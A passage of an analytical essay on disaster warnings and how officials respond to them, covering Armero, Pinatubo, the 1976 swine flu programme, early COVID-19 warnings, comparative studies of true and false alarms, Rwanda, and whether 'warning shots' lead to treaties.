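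Minard Hall, a volcanologist who had visited Ruiz before the eruption, cautions in *Chronology of the principal scientific and governmental actions* (1990) that the fumbling is apparent only in hindsight. Voight is harsher and blames "cumulative human error". Hindsight bias probably makes the months of delay look more foolish than they were, since scientists could not predict the date of the eruption. It explains less about the last evening, when a committee with a map in front of it named the town as in danger six hours before the mud arrived.

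### Pinatubo, 1991

Mount Pinatubo, in the Philippines, had not erupted for about 500 years, and many people who lived around it did not believe it was a volcano. Scientists who worked there describe the crisis in *Fire and Mud*, a volume published with the USGS. Its most useful chapter on the decisions is "Eruption Hazard Assessments and Warnings", by Raymundo Punongbayan, Newhall and colleagues. They include members of both the USGS and the Philippine Institute of Volcanology and Seismology (PHIVOLCS), which Punongbayan directed, so they are partly judging their own work.

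The first warning came from the Aetas, an indigenous people who lived on the mountain. In August 1990, after a large earthquake 100 km away, they and Sister Emma Fondevilla, a missionary, reported rumbling and cracks in the ground. A PHIVOLCS team blamed the earthquake's aftershocks and heavy rain, and told local officials that the volcano was not the cause. On 2 April 1991 explosions opened new steam vents, and Sister Emma went back to PHIVOLCS the next day. The scientists did not yet know whether an eruption was coming, but this time they recommended evacuating everyone within 10 km. About 5,000 Aetas moved to camps.

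Three American volcanologists arrived on 23 April with a large supply of portable equipment. The joint team had to decide whether the earthquakes came from hot groundwater, slipping faults or rising magma. By 7 May its instruments were locating earthquakes almost as they happened, and one cluster was 4 to 6 km down, too deep for groundwater to be the cause. On 13 May the scientists found that the vents were emitting about 500 tonnes a day of sulphur dioxide, a gas that magma releases, which ruled out faults as the sole explanation. Over the next two weeks the amount rose tenfold, so they concluded that the magma was getting closer to the surface, although later analysis suggested another possible reason for the increase.

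The scientists also dated charcoal from old volcanic deposits, which suggested that Pinatubo erupted every 500 to 1,000 years. All the past eruptions they could recognise had been large, so they told officials that they did not know whether the volcano would erupt, but that if it did, the eruption would almost certainly be big. This kept uncertainty about whether it would erupt from making the danger sound small.

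On 13 May the team introduced five alert levels, and PHIVOLCS recommended wider evacuations as the unrest grew:

| Level | What scientists observed | What it meant | Date declared | Evacuation radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Slight unrest | No eruption imminent | Not used before the eruption | None |
| 2 | Moderate unrest and signs of magma | Could eventually lead to an eruption | 13 May | 10 km |
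| 3 | High and increasing unrest | Eruption possible within two weeks | 5 June | 10 km |
| 4 | Intense unrest | Eruption possible within 24 hours | 7 June | 20 km |
| 5 | Eruption in progress | Eruption in progress | 9 June | 20 km, later 30 and 40 km |

The scientists meant the levels to describe the state of the volcano, not to predict an eruption. At Level 3, "possible within two weeks" meant only that the scientists could no longer promise two weeks of safety. Journalists and the public first thought an eruption would come in exactly two weeks, and then that it would come at some point within two weeks. But officials understood that each level was more serious than the one before. Civil defence agencies and the American commanders at Clark Air Base, on the eastern side of the volcano, based their own response plans loosely on the levels.

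The team also agreed in advance to wait a week after activity decreased before lowering the alert from Level 4 to Level 3, because some volcanoes become quiet just before they erupt. This protected the scientists from pressure to call off an evacuation on the first quiet day.

On 17 May the scientists showed the head of the Office of Civil Defense and the commanders at Clark a probability tree, a diagram with an estimated chance for each possible outcome. It made the main uncertainties clear, but the scientists worried that the subjective numbers made them seem to know more than they did. On 23 May they presented a hazard map to provincial officials in Pampanga and to President Corazon Aquino and her cabinet. They had based the map on the worst of the prehistoric eruptions, though they feared this might overstate the danger.

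### Maurice Krafft's film

Many people at these briefings could not picture a pyroclastic flow, a cloud of hot ash and gas that races along the ground and kills nearly everyone in its path. Some suspected the scientists of seeking headlines, raising money for their agencies, grabbing land or serving the American military, which was then negotiating to keep its bases. To persuade them, the team showed an advance copy of *Understanding Volcanic Hazards*, a film that the French volcanologist Maurice Krafft had made in response to Armero. It included shocking footage of what pyroclastic flows and mudflows do to people and houses.

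The scientists showed parts of the film to audiences ranging from Aquino to villagers, and made about 50 copies for people to keep. Viewers were usually shocked at first, and many refused to believe it, but some sceptics gradually changed their minds and began to prepare. A colleague objected that the film showed only dramatic, fairly large eruptions and might exaggerate the danger. Punongbayan and colleagues shared the worry but decided that people needed strong images. They kept the film off broadcast television, apart from a short segment early on, and later regretted that decision.

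Showing the film was alarm framing by the ordinary definition, but the scientists used it to explain a danger they had carefully assessed. It frightened people about the same kinds of flow that the team had found in the geological record and mapped. Armero's mayor had heard that mud was coming but did not know what that meant, and Krafft's footage could give people that understanding.

The evidence that the film itself saved lives is suggestive but weak. For *People's Response to Eruption Warning*, Tayag, Insauriga and colleagues interviewed 234 people from the danger zones within a month of the eruption. The respondents reached through LAKAS, an Aeta organisation, had seen the film, and all of them had prepared and left promptly except one old man who preferred to die at home. But they might have left just as promptly without the film, because their communities had also heard explanations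 in person, LAKAS made sure that everyone received each warning, and its members had helped report the first signs of volcanic unrest.

Elsewhere, 18% of the people who had heard a warning in advance took no protective action. Some thought the eruption would not reach them. Others did not want to abandon their crops at harvest time, had no transport, or trusted their god, Apo Namalyari, to protect them. One group of Aetas tried to board evacuation buses but could not read the signs showing which village each bus was for. After getting on the wrong bus twice, they were so embarrassed that they went back up the mountain. Villagers at Lomboy finally agreed to leave but put it off until morning. They sheltered in what they called caves, where pyroclastic flows killed them that night. Better wording might have persuaded some of the doubters, but the Aetas at the buses needed someone to show them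 which bus to board.

### Days before the eruption

Even at Pinatubo, fear of a false alarm slowed the scientists down. On 3 June they discussed raising the alert to Level 3 but decided to wait, because activity had risen and fallen for weeks. They raised it to Level 3 on 5 June and to Level 4 two days later. When 24 hours passed without an explosive eruption, journalists complained that the prediction had failed.

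On 9 June observers west of the volcano mistakenly reported a pyroclastic flow, and PHIVOLCS raised the alert to Level 5. Punongbayan and colleagues think the higher alert persuaded more people to flee before the large eruptions began. The next day the Americans moved 14,500 people out of Clark Air Base. The mayor of nearby Angeles City accused them of overreacting and causing panic.

Large explosions began on 12 June, and the climactic eruption came on 15 June. By then more than 60,000 people had left, and the scientists estimate that over 20,000 of them would certainly have died if they had stayed. The eruption killed between 200 and 300 people. Pyroclastic flows covered very nearly the area shown on the map, but most of the deaths, about 180, occurred when roofs collapsed under the weight of ash soaked by a typhoon. The scientists had treated ash as more of a nuisance than a deadly hazard,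 so their warning about it had been too mild. In retrospect, they thought they should have worried less about overstating the danger and more about speeding up the evacuation.

The contrast with Armero does not show that a film or an alert scale explains the different outcomes. Pinatubo had erupted visibly for three days before the climax, while Armero's residents had about two hours, at night and in a storm, after the main eruption of Ruiz. The two governments also had different resources. Scientists at Ruiz collected the seismograph records the day after the eruption, while the team at Pinatubo received its data almost immediately and could use American helicopters.

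Politics was difficult in both countries, so neither had an obvious political advantage. At Pinatubo, two of the three provincial governorships were in dispute, a national election was a year away, and guerrillas operated on the mountain. But the people evacuated first were mostly poor villagers, whose departure cost the national economy less than emptying a commercial town would have. The Americans also had a base at the edge of the hazard zone and the means to evacuate it themselves.

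Officials and scientists at Pinatubo had the advantage of remembering the 1985 disaster at Ruiz. Krafft had made his film because of it, and Punongbayan and colleagues write that they were determined not to let such a tragedy happen again. They recommend that in future crises, leaders who have averted or failed to avert a disaster speak to their counterparts, since a mayor will listen to another mayor more readily than to a scientist.

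Such memories can also make officials too quick to act. Three days after Armero, Colombia's communications minister wrongly announced on national radio and television that Ruiz had erupted again, and told people along the rivers to leave (Los Angeles Times, *False Alarm Spurs Fear of New Eruption*). In July 1992 PHIVOLCS declared Level 5 at Pinatubo because lava was slowly building a dome in the crater, though the dome posed little danger to people outside the 10 km zone. Some local officials remembered what Level 5 had meant a year earlier and ordered people outside the zone to leave. Tayag and colleagues found that 8% of the 130 residents they interviewed had received such an order.

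### Swine influenza, 1976

In 1976, American health officials also had a past disaster in mind, the influenza pandemic of 1918 and 1919, which had killed about half a million Americans. That winter, influenza spread among soldiers at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey. Harvey Fineberg told WNYC Studios that one soldier left his sick bed for a forced march, collapsed and died. The Centers for Disease Control (CDC) identified a swine influenza virus related to the one that experts blamed for the earlier pandemic.

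Joseph Califano became the secretary responsible for health the following year and asked Fineberg and the political scientist Richard Neustadt to find out what had gone wrong. *The Swine Flu Affair* (Neustadt and Fineberg, 1978) traces how a possible epidemic led to a decision to vaccinate the whole country. The virus had passed from person to person, and few people under 50 had antibodies against it. Many specialists also believed that influenza changed enough to cause a pandemic about once a decade, and the last had begun in 1968. But investigators had found no outbreak outside Fort Dix, and only one soldier had died.

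On 10 March the CDC's advisory committee on immunisation agreed that a pandemic was possible, but its members did not share numerical estimates of how likely it was. Experts interviewed later recalled private estimates from about 2% to 20% or more, a range wide enough to support quite different policies. Over the next few days officials began to describe the threat with more certainty, although there had been no new outbreak. Three days after the meeting David Sencer, the CDC's director, wrote a memorandum that described a "strong possibility" of widespread swine influenza. Less than a week after the meeting David Mathews, the health secretary, told the White House budget director in writing that there was evidence an epidemic would come that autumn, and that projections were for it to kill a million Americans.

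Sencer had a serious argument for acting. Manufacturers grew the vaccine in hens' eggs and had to start soon to have enough by autumn. He wrote that the administration could tolerate unnecessary health spending better than unnecessary death and illness. The programme's first budget was about $135 million. If there was even a 2% chance of an epidemic that would kill 100,000 Americans, that budget came to less than $70,000 per expected death, so buying vaccine could easily pass the cost-loss test.

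But making the vaccine did not commit officials to injecting it. Russell Alexander, a public health professor on the advisory committee, suggested storing it until a dangerous pandemic was clearly under way. He later told Neustadt and Fineberg that one should be conservative about putting foreign material into people, especially 200 million of them. He was quiet and did not press the point, and some colleagues barely remembered him raising it. They found him easy to discount because he was known for caution. Calm language did not help him, although a more forceful speaker with the same reputation might have failed too.

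Mathews asked about the probability and was told it was unknown. He reasoned that it must be above zero, and that a politician could not tell voters after an epidemic that the odds had been too low to bother. By that reasoning, a stated figure of 2% would not have changed his mind about acting. But it might have made storing the vaccine look more sensible, because he would have seen how likely the injections were to be unnecessary.

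On 24 March President Gerald Ford met experts including Jonas Salk and Albert Sabin, the developers of the two main polio vaccines. He asked whether anyone disagreed and offered to speak in private with anyone who had doubts, but nobody came forward. Ford then announced on television that the government would offer vaccine to every American. He had lost a primary to Ronald Reagan the day before, and critics suspected him of seeking votes, though the experts' unanimous advice is a simpler explanation.

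No outbreak appeared anywhere over the summer, including in the southern hemisphere's influenza season. Officials should have reconsidered the decision then, but they were occupied with other problems. Insurers refused to cover the manufacturers until Congress made the government liable for most claims. Vaccination began on 1 October. Within two weeks three elderly people in Pittsburgh died soon after their injections, and several states suspended their programmes, although investigators found no sign that the vaccine was responsible. Ford was vaccinated on television to reassure the public.

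The government stopped the programme on 16 December, after doctors reported cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a disorder that can cause paralysis and occasionally death. By then, more than 40 million Americans had received the vaccine. Researchers later estimated the added risk at roughly one case per 100,000 people vaccinated. The epidemic never came, so researchers who classify warnings usually count the episode as a false alarm.

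Sencer's vaccine would have saved many lives if the virus had spread, so he can't be faulted on the outcome alone. Neustadt and Fineberg criticise how the officials reasoned. They find that specialists were too confident in theories built on little evidence, that some were eager to make their political superiors do the right thing, and that the government decided more in March than it needed to. The small risk of Guillain-Barré syndrome would have been worth taking during a pandemic, but it was a reason to keep the vaccine in storage unless one began.

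### Early warnings about COVID-19

On 30 December 2019 Li Wenliang, an eye doctor in Wuhan, told colleagues in a private chat group about patients with a disease that resembled SARS. Police reprimanded him for spreading what they called false statements. On 30 January 2020 the World Health Organization declared an international emergency, its highest formal alert at the time.

A day earlier Peter Navarro, a trade adviser to President Donald Trump, had warned the White House in a memorandum that the new coronavirus might kill more than half a million Americans. He calculated that the government should immediately ban travel from China if the chance of a pandemic was above roughly 1%, a threshold for action of the kind the advisers of 1976 had not given. But he had long argued for tougher policies towards China, which gave colleagues a reason to discount him, and the warning reached only people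 in government. Trump restricted travel from China two days after the memorandum, but he and his officials did much less to prepare for the virus inside the country.

Nancy Messonnier, who led the CDC's work on respiratory diseases, gave the public a clearer warning on 25 February. According to the CDC's transcript (2020), she said that community spread was "not so much a question of if this will happen anymore" as of when it would happen and how many people would become severely ill. She explained that the consequences might include closed schools, remote work and cancelled gatherings. She said she had told her children that the family needed to prepare for "significant disruption of our lives", and had asked her local school superintendent about plans for closures.

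Messonnier's language was sober, but she did not play down the danger. She separated her confidence that the virus would spread from her uncertainty about how severe the outbreak would be. She said it could be "reasonably mild" or "very severe", and that the CDC did not yet know which. She gave no probability for either, even when a reporter asked whether the country faced an extremely strong chance of a serious outbreak. She asked people to plan, which took little effort, and said she would rather the country turn out to be over-prepared than under-prepared. Her story about her children was also a social signal, because it showed listeners that she was following her own advice.

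Reporters noticed the change at once. One asked Messonnier why her remarks were more urgent, and she replied that the CDC had become more concerned because of data from other countries. ABC11's *CDC warns to prepare for spread of coronavirus symptoms, cases* (2020) called her statement "what appears to be a strong warning". The S&P 500 share index fell by about 3% that day. It had also fallen by more than 3% the day before, as the outbreak grew in Italy, so her warning can't have caused the whole two-day decline and may have caused little of it.

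More senior officials soon contradicted her. Within hours, Larry Kudlow, Trump's chief economic adviser, said on television that the United States had contained the virus and called the containment "pretty close to airtight". At a White House press conference the next evening, recorded in Rev's *Donald Trump Coronavirus Press Conference Transcript* (2020), Trump said the number of American cases would soon be close to zero and that he did not think wider spread was inevitable.

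The low number of known cases was poor evidence for these reassurances. Messonnier had reported only 14 cases, not counting Americans brought home from abroad, and all 14 were travellers or their close contacts. But the CDC was mainly testing these groups, and a fault in its test kits left only 12 state and local laboratories able to use them, so officials were unlikely to find infections spreading among other people. On 28 February Messonnier told reporters about a patient whose source of infection nobody could identify.

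Trump was angry about Messonnier's briefing, according to later testimony and news reports. He put Vice President Mike Pence in charge of the response, and Pence's office began to control what health officials said in public. In March the CDC stopped its regular briefings for more than two months. Messonnier later told a House committee that she had meant to get the public's attention. She did, but people then had to choose between her warning and the president's reassurance. Trump had privately called the virus deadly on 7 February, and he told the journalist Bob Woodward in March that he liked to play it down to avoid a panic. Although he knew of the danger, the White House did not ask Americans to avoid gatherings and work from home if they could until 16 March, nearly three weeks after Messonnier had told them to prepare for such measures.

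### What inquiries found about the delay

The Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response, which the World Health Organization set up, reported in 2021 that too many governments had chosen to wait and see. It called February 2020 a lost month. The UK COVID-19 Inquiry, led by the former judge Heather Hallett, used the same phrase about Britain in its November 2025 report on political decisions. The inquiry found that all four UK governments did "too little, too late", and that ministers and officials should have recognised the seriousness of the threat by the end of January.

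Boris Johnson, the prime minister, did not chair a meeting of the government's emergency committee on the virus until 2 March. On 16 March he advised people to avoid unnecessary contact, and on 23 March he announced a compulsory lockdown. The inquiry cited modelling which suggested that locking down a week earlier would have prevented about 23,000 deaths in England by July, nearly half of the total in the first wave. The estimate has a wide margin of error because nobody can observe how people would have behaved under an earlier lockdown. The inquiry also concluded that ministers might have avoided a lockdown altogether if they had introduced milder measures sooner.

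Scientists also contributed to the delay. Some officials feared that people would tire of restrictions if they started too early, but the inquiry found no basis for this idea in behavioural science. Its first report, in 2024, found that Britain had prepared mainly for influenza, and that ministers heard too narrow a range of scientific opinion and did not challenge it enough. Ford's advisers had given him the same false impression of agreement, but they unanimously advised him to act quickly.

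### Probabilities, decision points and blame

Officials can use a stated probability only if they have a choice that depends on it. The commanders who saw the probability tree at Pinatubo were planning for several outcomes, so the estimates could help them decide how much to prepare for each. Most other people there wanted a single best guess and had no easy way to take the uncertainty into account. The scientists often gave them a best guess, partly because they feared that dwelling on uncertainty would make them seem incompetent. In 1976 Mathews would probably have acted on any probability above zero, but he might have chosen storing the vaccine over giving it if someone had offered him both options along with an estimate of the probability.

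Alexander had also asked his colleagues what new information, and from where, would lead them to store the vaccine instead of using it. They never settled on an answer. Neustadt and the historian Ernest May later recommended the question to other decision-makers in their book *Thinking in Time* (1986). In 1977 the General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, similarly advised health officials who must act on very limited evidence to set points in advance at which they will formally reconsider. A review in August 1976, for example, could have taken into account the quiet winter in the Southern Hemisphere. Neustadt and Fineberg discuss the GAO's advice in *Reflections*, a chapter of their own book.

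The alert levels at Pinatubo worked fairly well as agreed triggers for action. Most evacuations followed the levels, the hazard map and the recommended radii, and officials had begun planning for them weeks earlier. The space agencies applied the same principle when they agreed on a threshold of 1% impact probability for asteroids. By contrast, Messonnier had a 2017 document listing measures communities could take in a pandemic, but she left each community to decide when to begin. Agreed levels also need revision. After the confusion of 1992, PHIVOLCS reserved Level 5 for large explosive eruptions and changed "within 24 hours" at Level 4 to "within hours to days".

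An agreed plan may also make officials less afraid of blame, because they can point to the rule they followed if the danger doesn't appear. Colombian officials had no such plan in October 1985, so they would have had to order an evacuation on their own judgement and risk being wrong. Fear of blame can also lead officials to act. It pushed Mathews towards a vaccination programme because he imagined voters asking why he had done nothing, and in 1992 it probably influenced the local officials near Pinatubo who said they wanted to play it safe.

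People who give warnings can suffer for it whether or not they are right. Califano dismissed Sencer in February 1977, after the epidemic Sencer had warned about did not occur. Messonnier was right about the coronavirus, but the White House removed her from public view within weeks. A scientist who watched both careers could reasonably conclude that saying less was safer.

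## Studies that compare many warnings at once

Sencer and Messonnier dealt with different viruses and different presidents, and nobody can rerun either crisis with one detail changed. Comparing many warnings at once partly addresses this problem. Researchers have tried it with samples ranging from four conflicts to 88 alleged false alarms. Some looked for early signs that a warning was true and others looked for what made people accept it, but hardly any scored tone directly.

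### Early signs that a warning is true

In 1977 Edward Lawless published *Technology and Social Shock*, a collection of more than 40 case studies of public alarm over technology. He and his team meant the cases to represent the technical worries then in the news. Decades later, when scientists had settled many of the disputes, the sociologist Allan Mazur returned to the collection in *True Warnings and False Alarms* (2010). He dropped cases that involved no serious threat to human health, such as a quarrel over the authenticity of an antique statue, and kept 31. These included thalidomide, asbestos, DDT, fluoride in drinking water and the x-ray machines that shops used for fitting shoes.

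Mazur relied on bodies such as the National Academy of Sciences to judge the science, even when some experts disagreed, because he thought one could find an expert to defend nearly every warning on the list. Where the evidence was inconclusive, he followed regulators. For example, nobody knew whether very low doses of x-rays do any harm, but regulators agreed that people should avoid them unless there was a good reason to have them, so he counted that warning as true.

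He then looked for features that an attentive newspaper reader could have noticed at the start. He recorded who had first told a journalist about the danger, whether the people behind the warning already disliked the producer, whether anyone had made unusual efforts to increase the coverage, and whether the warning had grown out of an already popular issue.

*True Warnings and False Alarms*, a review in the book publisher's magazine, *Resources*, reports that 18 of the 31 warnings were true and 13 were false. Warnings that reached the press from scientists doing ordinary research at recognised institutions were true more than twice as often as those from government officials or citizen advocates. Warnings that appeared on their own were more likely to be true than those that came amid other health scares.

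Mazur found that hyped warnings, which sources or journalists had made unusual efforts to publicize, were true about as often as the rest. Hype is the closest he came to measuring tone, and the result weakens one common reason for dismissing an excited warning. But people can campaign for coverage in calm language, and Mazur did not test whether hype persuades officials to act.

Thirty-one cases is a small sample. Suppose, using invented numbers that fit his totals, that scientists gave 15 of the warnings and were right about 12, while other people gave 16 and were right about six. A gap at least that large in the scientists' favour would occur by chance about one time in fifty. If later research showed that two of the scientists' 12 correct warnings were wrong, a gap at least as large as the remaining one would occur by chance about one time in ten.

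Even a strong pattern would have important exceptions, such as Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring*, which warned the public about DDT in 1962. Carson wrote as a journalist and citizen, not as a researcher at a scientific institution, and her readers remembered recent alarms over thalidomide and contaminated cranberries. Mazur judged her warning to be true, but an official who applied his two signs would have discounted it.

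### Counting false alarms

Critics of regulation often say that governments act on too many false alarms. They usually blame the precautionary principle, the idea that officials may restrict a suspected danger before it is proven. Steffen Foss Hansen and Tickner tested this complaint in *The precautionary principle and false alarms* by checking the critics' own examples. They had first published the analysis with Krayer von Krauss in 2007, in *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*.

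They searched books, articles and websites and interviewed people from universities, industry, campaign groups and think tanks, which gave them 88 alleged false alarms. They accepted a case only if regulators had taken action against the suspected danger and later evidence gave at least "high confidence", which began at 67%, that the danger did not exist. Their case list gives these totals:

| Verdict | Cases | Example |
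|---|---|---|
| Evidence still unsettled | 32 | Mobile phones |
| Real risk | 28 | Acid rain |
| Alarm, but no regulation | 11 | Measles vaccine and autism |
| Critics considered only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Reducing one risk could increase another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| Genuine false alarm | 4 | Saccharin |

The four genuine cases were the 1976 vaccination programme, American warning labels on saccharin, American regulators' long reluctance to approve irradiated food, and a 1971 decision to plant extra maize in case a blight returned. Hansen and Tickner found little in common among them. They also thought some of the decisions were reasonable when officials made them. Saccharin, for example, gave rats bladder cancer, and nobody could have known then that the mechanism didn't matter in humans.

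Hansen and Tickner's result depends heavily on how they defined a false alarm. In 1998 Andrew Wakefield and colleagues published a study of 12 children that suggested a link between the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine and autism. Large studies found no link, but fewer British parents had their children vaccinated. Most people would call this a harmful false alarm, but Hansen and Tickner excluded it because no government had restricted the vaccine.

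The definition also favours regulators when the evidence is unsettled, because a case counts as needless regulation only if scientists are fairly sure there was no danger. Excluding the 32 unsettled cases raises the share of genuine false alarms only from about 5% to 7%, but a reader less inclined to precaution would have counted some of those cases as false alarms. Mazur, for instance, thought scientists could say with confidence that silicone breast implants do not cause degenerative disease, while Hansen and Tickner listed implants as unsettled. Hansen and Tickner took seven of their 88 cases at least partly from Mazur's book. They accepted none of the seven as false alarms and classified two, mercury in fish and monosodium glutamate, as real risks.

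Hansen and Tickner conclude that false alarms are "few and far between" compared with missed warnings. Their evidence doesn't establish this, because they didn't count missed warnings in the same way. They also started from cases that critics had complained about, so they learned more about how accurate the critics were than about how often regulators are wrong. To measure the regulators' error rate, researchers would have to sample regulations without knowing how each had turned out.

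Hansen and Tickner suggest several reasons why false alarms might be rare. Courts review regulations, agencies have to weigh costs and benefits, and companies challenge decisions that hurt them. If these obstacles stop most mistaken regulations, they probably also stop some justified ones. They would also partly explain the low number of false alarms, so officials who removed them to act sooner should expect more false alarms than Hansen and Tickner found.

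### Why officials accept some warnings about war

For *Warning about War* (2019), Meyer, De Franco and Otto studied the warnings before and during the conflicts in Rwanda in 1994, Darfur in 2003 and 2004, Georgia in 2008 and Ukraine in 2013 and 2014. They compared the United States, Britain and Germany, along with the United Nations, the European Union and the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe. They treated each warning as an attempt to persuade, so they asked who was trying to persuade whom and what made it difficult.

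Some warnings came from diplomats and intelligence analysts, who reported to their superiors within their own organisations. Others came from journalists and staff of non-governmental organisations, who tried to influence governments from outside. These routes interact, since officials read newspapers, and a minister who has seen a crisis on television may be more willing to believe an analyst's report about it. In *Explaining Differences in Persuasiveness*, Meyer, De Franco and Otto (2019) follow warnings through the European Union before the war in Georgia and ask how far recipients noticed them, accepted them and mobilised in response.

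The concluding chapter, *When Are Warnings Heeded and What Can Warners Do?* (2019), lists six factors that mattered most across the cases. Two concern the people who warn: the ability and credibility of officials inside the system, and how actively a small group of highly credible outsiders takes up the issue. The others are how hard the conflict is to diagnose, the recipients' political stake in the country, how many other issues compete for their attention, and what policy they already favour.

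Tone isn't one of the six, but the researchers found a problem with wording. Most reports about these countries either weren't presented as warnings or contained warnings that were heavily hedged, obscure or buried in routine reporting. A busy official could miss the warning in such a report, as a reader of Bohr's letter to Churchill might have done. An analyst could make the warning clear without using frightening language.

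The emphasis on credibility makes sense because a minister can't check a report from a distant province. She has to rely on what she knows about the sender: whether he has been right before, whether he exaggerates, and whether he understands what she can do. The chapter *What Makes Individual Officials Persuasive Warners?* (2019) examines this through the case of Darfur. Meyer's example of a successful warning that mentioned evangelical voters also fits this explanation, since only someone who knew the recipients well could have written it.

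Mukesh Kapila, the senior United Nations official in Sudan, first warned about Darfur through official channels, with little effect. On 19 March 2004 he told BBC radio that the only difference between Rwanda and Darfur was the number of people involved. Two weeks later the Security Council heard a briefing on Darfur, but it did not demand that Sudan disarm the militias until 30 July. Kapila's public alarm probably helped to get the Council's attention, but his language wasn't the only reason. His rank made the comparison with Rwanda hard to ignore, and the tenth anniversary of the genocide there was only weeks away.

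### Rwanda and hindsight

Meyer and his co-authors think warnings of genocide were less clear than people often assume when they blame leaders' inaction on a lack of will, and that officials had a harder time knowing which ones to believe. War on the Rocks' *Beyond 'Do Something'* quotes Samantha Power's version of that explanation for Rwanda, "American leaders did not act because they did not want to," and calls the familiar story incomplete.

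The most famous warning is a cable that Roméo Dallaire, the Canadian general in command of the UN peacekeepers, sent to New York on 11 January 1994. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Lessons of the Rwandan Genocide* reports that an informant had orders to register all the Tutsi in Kigali and suspected that the purpose was to exterminate them. The informant said his men could kill up to 1,000 people in twenty minutes. UN officials told Dallaire to take his concerns to Rwanda's president, although members of the president's circle were preparing the killing. The Council concludes that the problem was a lack of early action rather than a lack of early warning.

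Dallaire's cable looked less clear in January than it does now. Its subject line was about protecting the informant, and Dallaire wrote that he could not rule out a trap. The office that received it was managing many other peacekeeping missions, and 18 American soldiers had died in a battle during the mission in Somalia three months earlier. Roberta Wohlstetter described the same difficulty in *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision* (1962). After the attack, historians could pick out the reports that had pointed to Hawaii, but officials had received them along with many others that pointed elsewhere.

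Hindsight bias makes it hard to recover that earlier uncertainty. Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated this in experiments he published in 1975. He gave participants an account of a little-known nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal and told some of them how it had ended, giving different groups different endings. Each group tended to think its ending had been more likely all along. The ending also affected which facts in the account participants judged relevant. The effect remained even when he asked people to answer as they would have without knowing the outcome.

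Hindsight bias can excuse officials only for the period when they were really uncertain. The genocide began on 7 April. On 21 April, after Dallaire and journalists in Kigali had reported mass killing, the Security Council voted to reduce its force from about 2,500 peacekeepers to 270. Unwillingness to risk soldiers explains that vote much better than disbelief does. So Power's explanation is strongest for April, and Meyer and his co-authors' for January.

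The two explanations also overlap. The six factors include leaders' political stakes and the policies they already favour, and either could look like a lack of will. The researchers' main improvement is to look for evidence of these motives beyond the inaction itself. Without that evidence, the argument is circular, because the only sign that leaders lacked will is that they did nothing.

### Cassandras chosen for being right

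In *Warnings: Finding Cassandras to Stop Catastrophes* (2017), Richard Clarke and R.P. Eddy try to teach readers to recognise good warnings. Clarke was a White House counterterrorism official who had warned about al-Qaeda before September 2001. The book tells the stories of experts who foresaw disasters, including the Fukushima nuclear accident and Bernard Madoff's fraud, but were ignored by officials. Clarke and Eddy then apply these lessons to people who are giving warnings now, including Hansen on rising seas, Robock on nuclear winter, Morrison on asteroids, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, on artificial intelligence.

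Clarke and Eddy group their criteria under four headings. The person warning is typically a proven expert who relies on data, feels personally responsible and often has an off-putting personality. The decision-maker may have a full agenda or assume that someone else is responsible. The issue may seem outlandish, or people may dismiss the disaster because nothing like it has happened before, which Clarke and Eddy call "Initial Occurrence Syndrome". The critics may have money or reputations invested in the opposite view, or may be scientists reluctant to speak before they are certain.

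These are sensible things to check, and several of the warnings in earlier sections did face Initial Occurrence Syndrome. But Clarke and Eddy chose their main historical cases because the people warning had been right. A professional investor makes this objection in *Book review*, a post on the blog Bayesian Investor. One of the book's heroes predicted that the bank Citigroup would come close to collapse in 2008. The reviewer replies that thousands of equally competent people claim that some company is in trouble, and that their correct warnings look much like their mistaken ones.

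Suppose 1,000 experts issue warnings and ten of them are right. All ten rely on data and are difficult to work with, but half of the other 990 share both traits. Someone who studied only the ten would find the traits in every case. But 505 experts have both traits, and only ten of those are right. Knowing that an expert has them raises the chance that the warning is right from 1% to about 2%, which helps, but far less than studying only the ten would suggest.

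The reviewer also tried the method on the warning about Madoff. The person who gave the warning scored high, the decision-makers scored moderately, and the issue and the critics scored low, so the reviewer would have given the warning a fairly low priority. For other warnings, including those about al-Qaeda in the late 1990s, the answer was "maybe".

Choosing cases by their outcome can mislead in the other direction too. All fourteen histories in the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* describe missed warnings. A reader who finds hesitant officials in every chapter may conclude that hesitation leads to disaster. To test that conclusion, the reader would need to know how often officials hesitated over warnings that turned out to be false.

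Clarke and Eddy include one useful contrast. Some Japanese experts knew that an enormous tsunami had struck the coast in 869, and warned that the country's defences were too low. Officials ignored most of them, but at one nuclear site the managers listened and the plant survived the tsunami of 2011. The only difference the *Book review* found in the book was that the successful expert sounded more confident, or perhaps louder. His position may matter more. The description fits Yanosuke Hirai, a former vice-president of the company that built the Onagawa plant, who insisted on a high site during planning.

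### When an accident leads to a treaty

Some people expect governments to ignore a danger until an event short of catastrophe, or "warning shot", makes it visible. A recent review for people who work on AI policy examines whether warning shots have led to international agreements.

| Event | International result |
|---|---|
| Three Mile Island, 1979 | No treaty; voluntary safety reviews of nuclear plants from 1982 |
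| Discovery of the ozone hole, 1985 | Montreal Protocol, 1987 |
| Chernobyl, 1986 | Two binding conventions within five months |
| SARS, 2003 | Revision of existing health regulations, 2005 |
| Ebola in West Africa, 2014 | No new binding agreement |
| COVID-19, from 2020 | Pandemic Agreement, 2025, with no power of enforcement and without the United States |

The review finds that an agreement is more likely when a capable international institution already exists, the cause of the harm is clear, the harm crosses borders, the main governments' interests are aligned, and a solution is ready. Chernobyl met all five conditions. Radioactive fallout reached Sweden within two days, and nobody could seriously dispute where it had come from. The International Atomic Energy Agency had nuclear experts and lawyers who could draft a treaty, and the Soviet Union was already a member. At Three Mile Island,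 by contrast, the harm stayed inside the United States, whose regulators could correct the failures themselves.

The light obligations in the Chernobyl conventions probably mattered as well. Governments had to notify other countries of an accident and help one another afterwards, but they did not have to close or rebuild any reactors. They did not adopt a binding treaty on the safety of the plants themselves until 1994, and it left each government to set most of the detailed standards. Governments may therefore respond quickly to a shock by agreeing to the least demanding part of the remedy.

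The review tests five conditions against only six events, so it can't show which conditions are necessary. The reviewers also knew the result in each case, which makes it easy to see favourable politics wherever governments reached an agreement. Ozone is a doubtful example of a warning shot because governments had begun to act before scientists discovered the hole. The reviewers call their conditions a rough map, not a predictive model.

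### The Year 2000 problem

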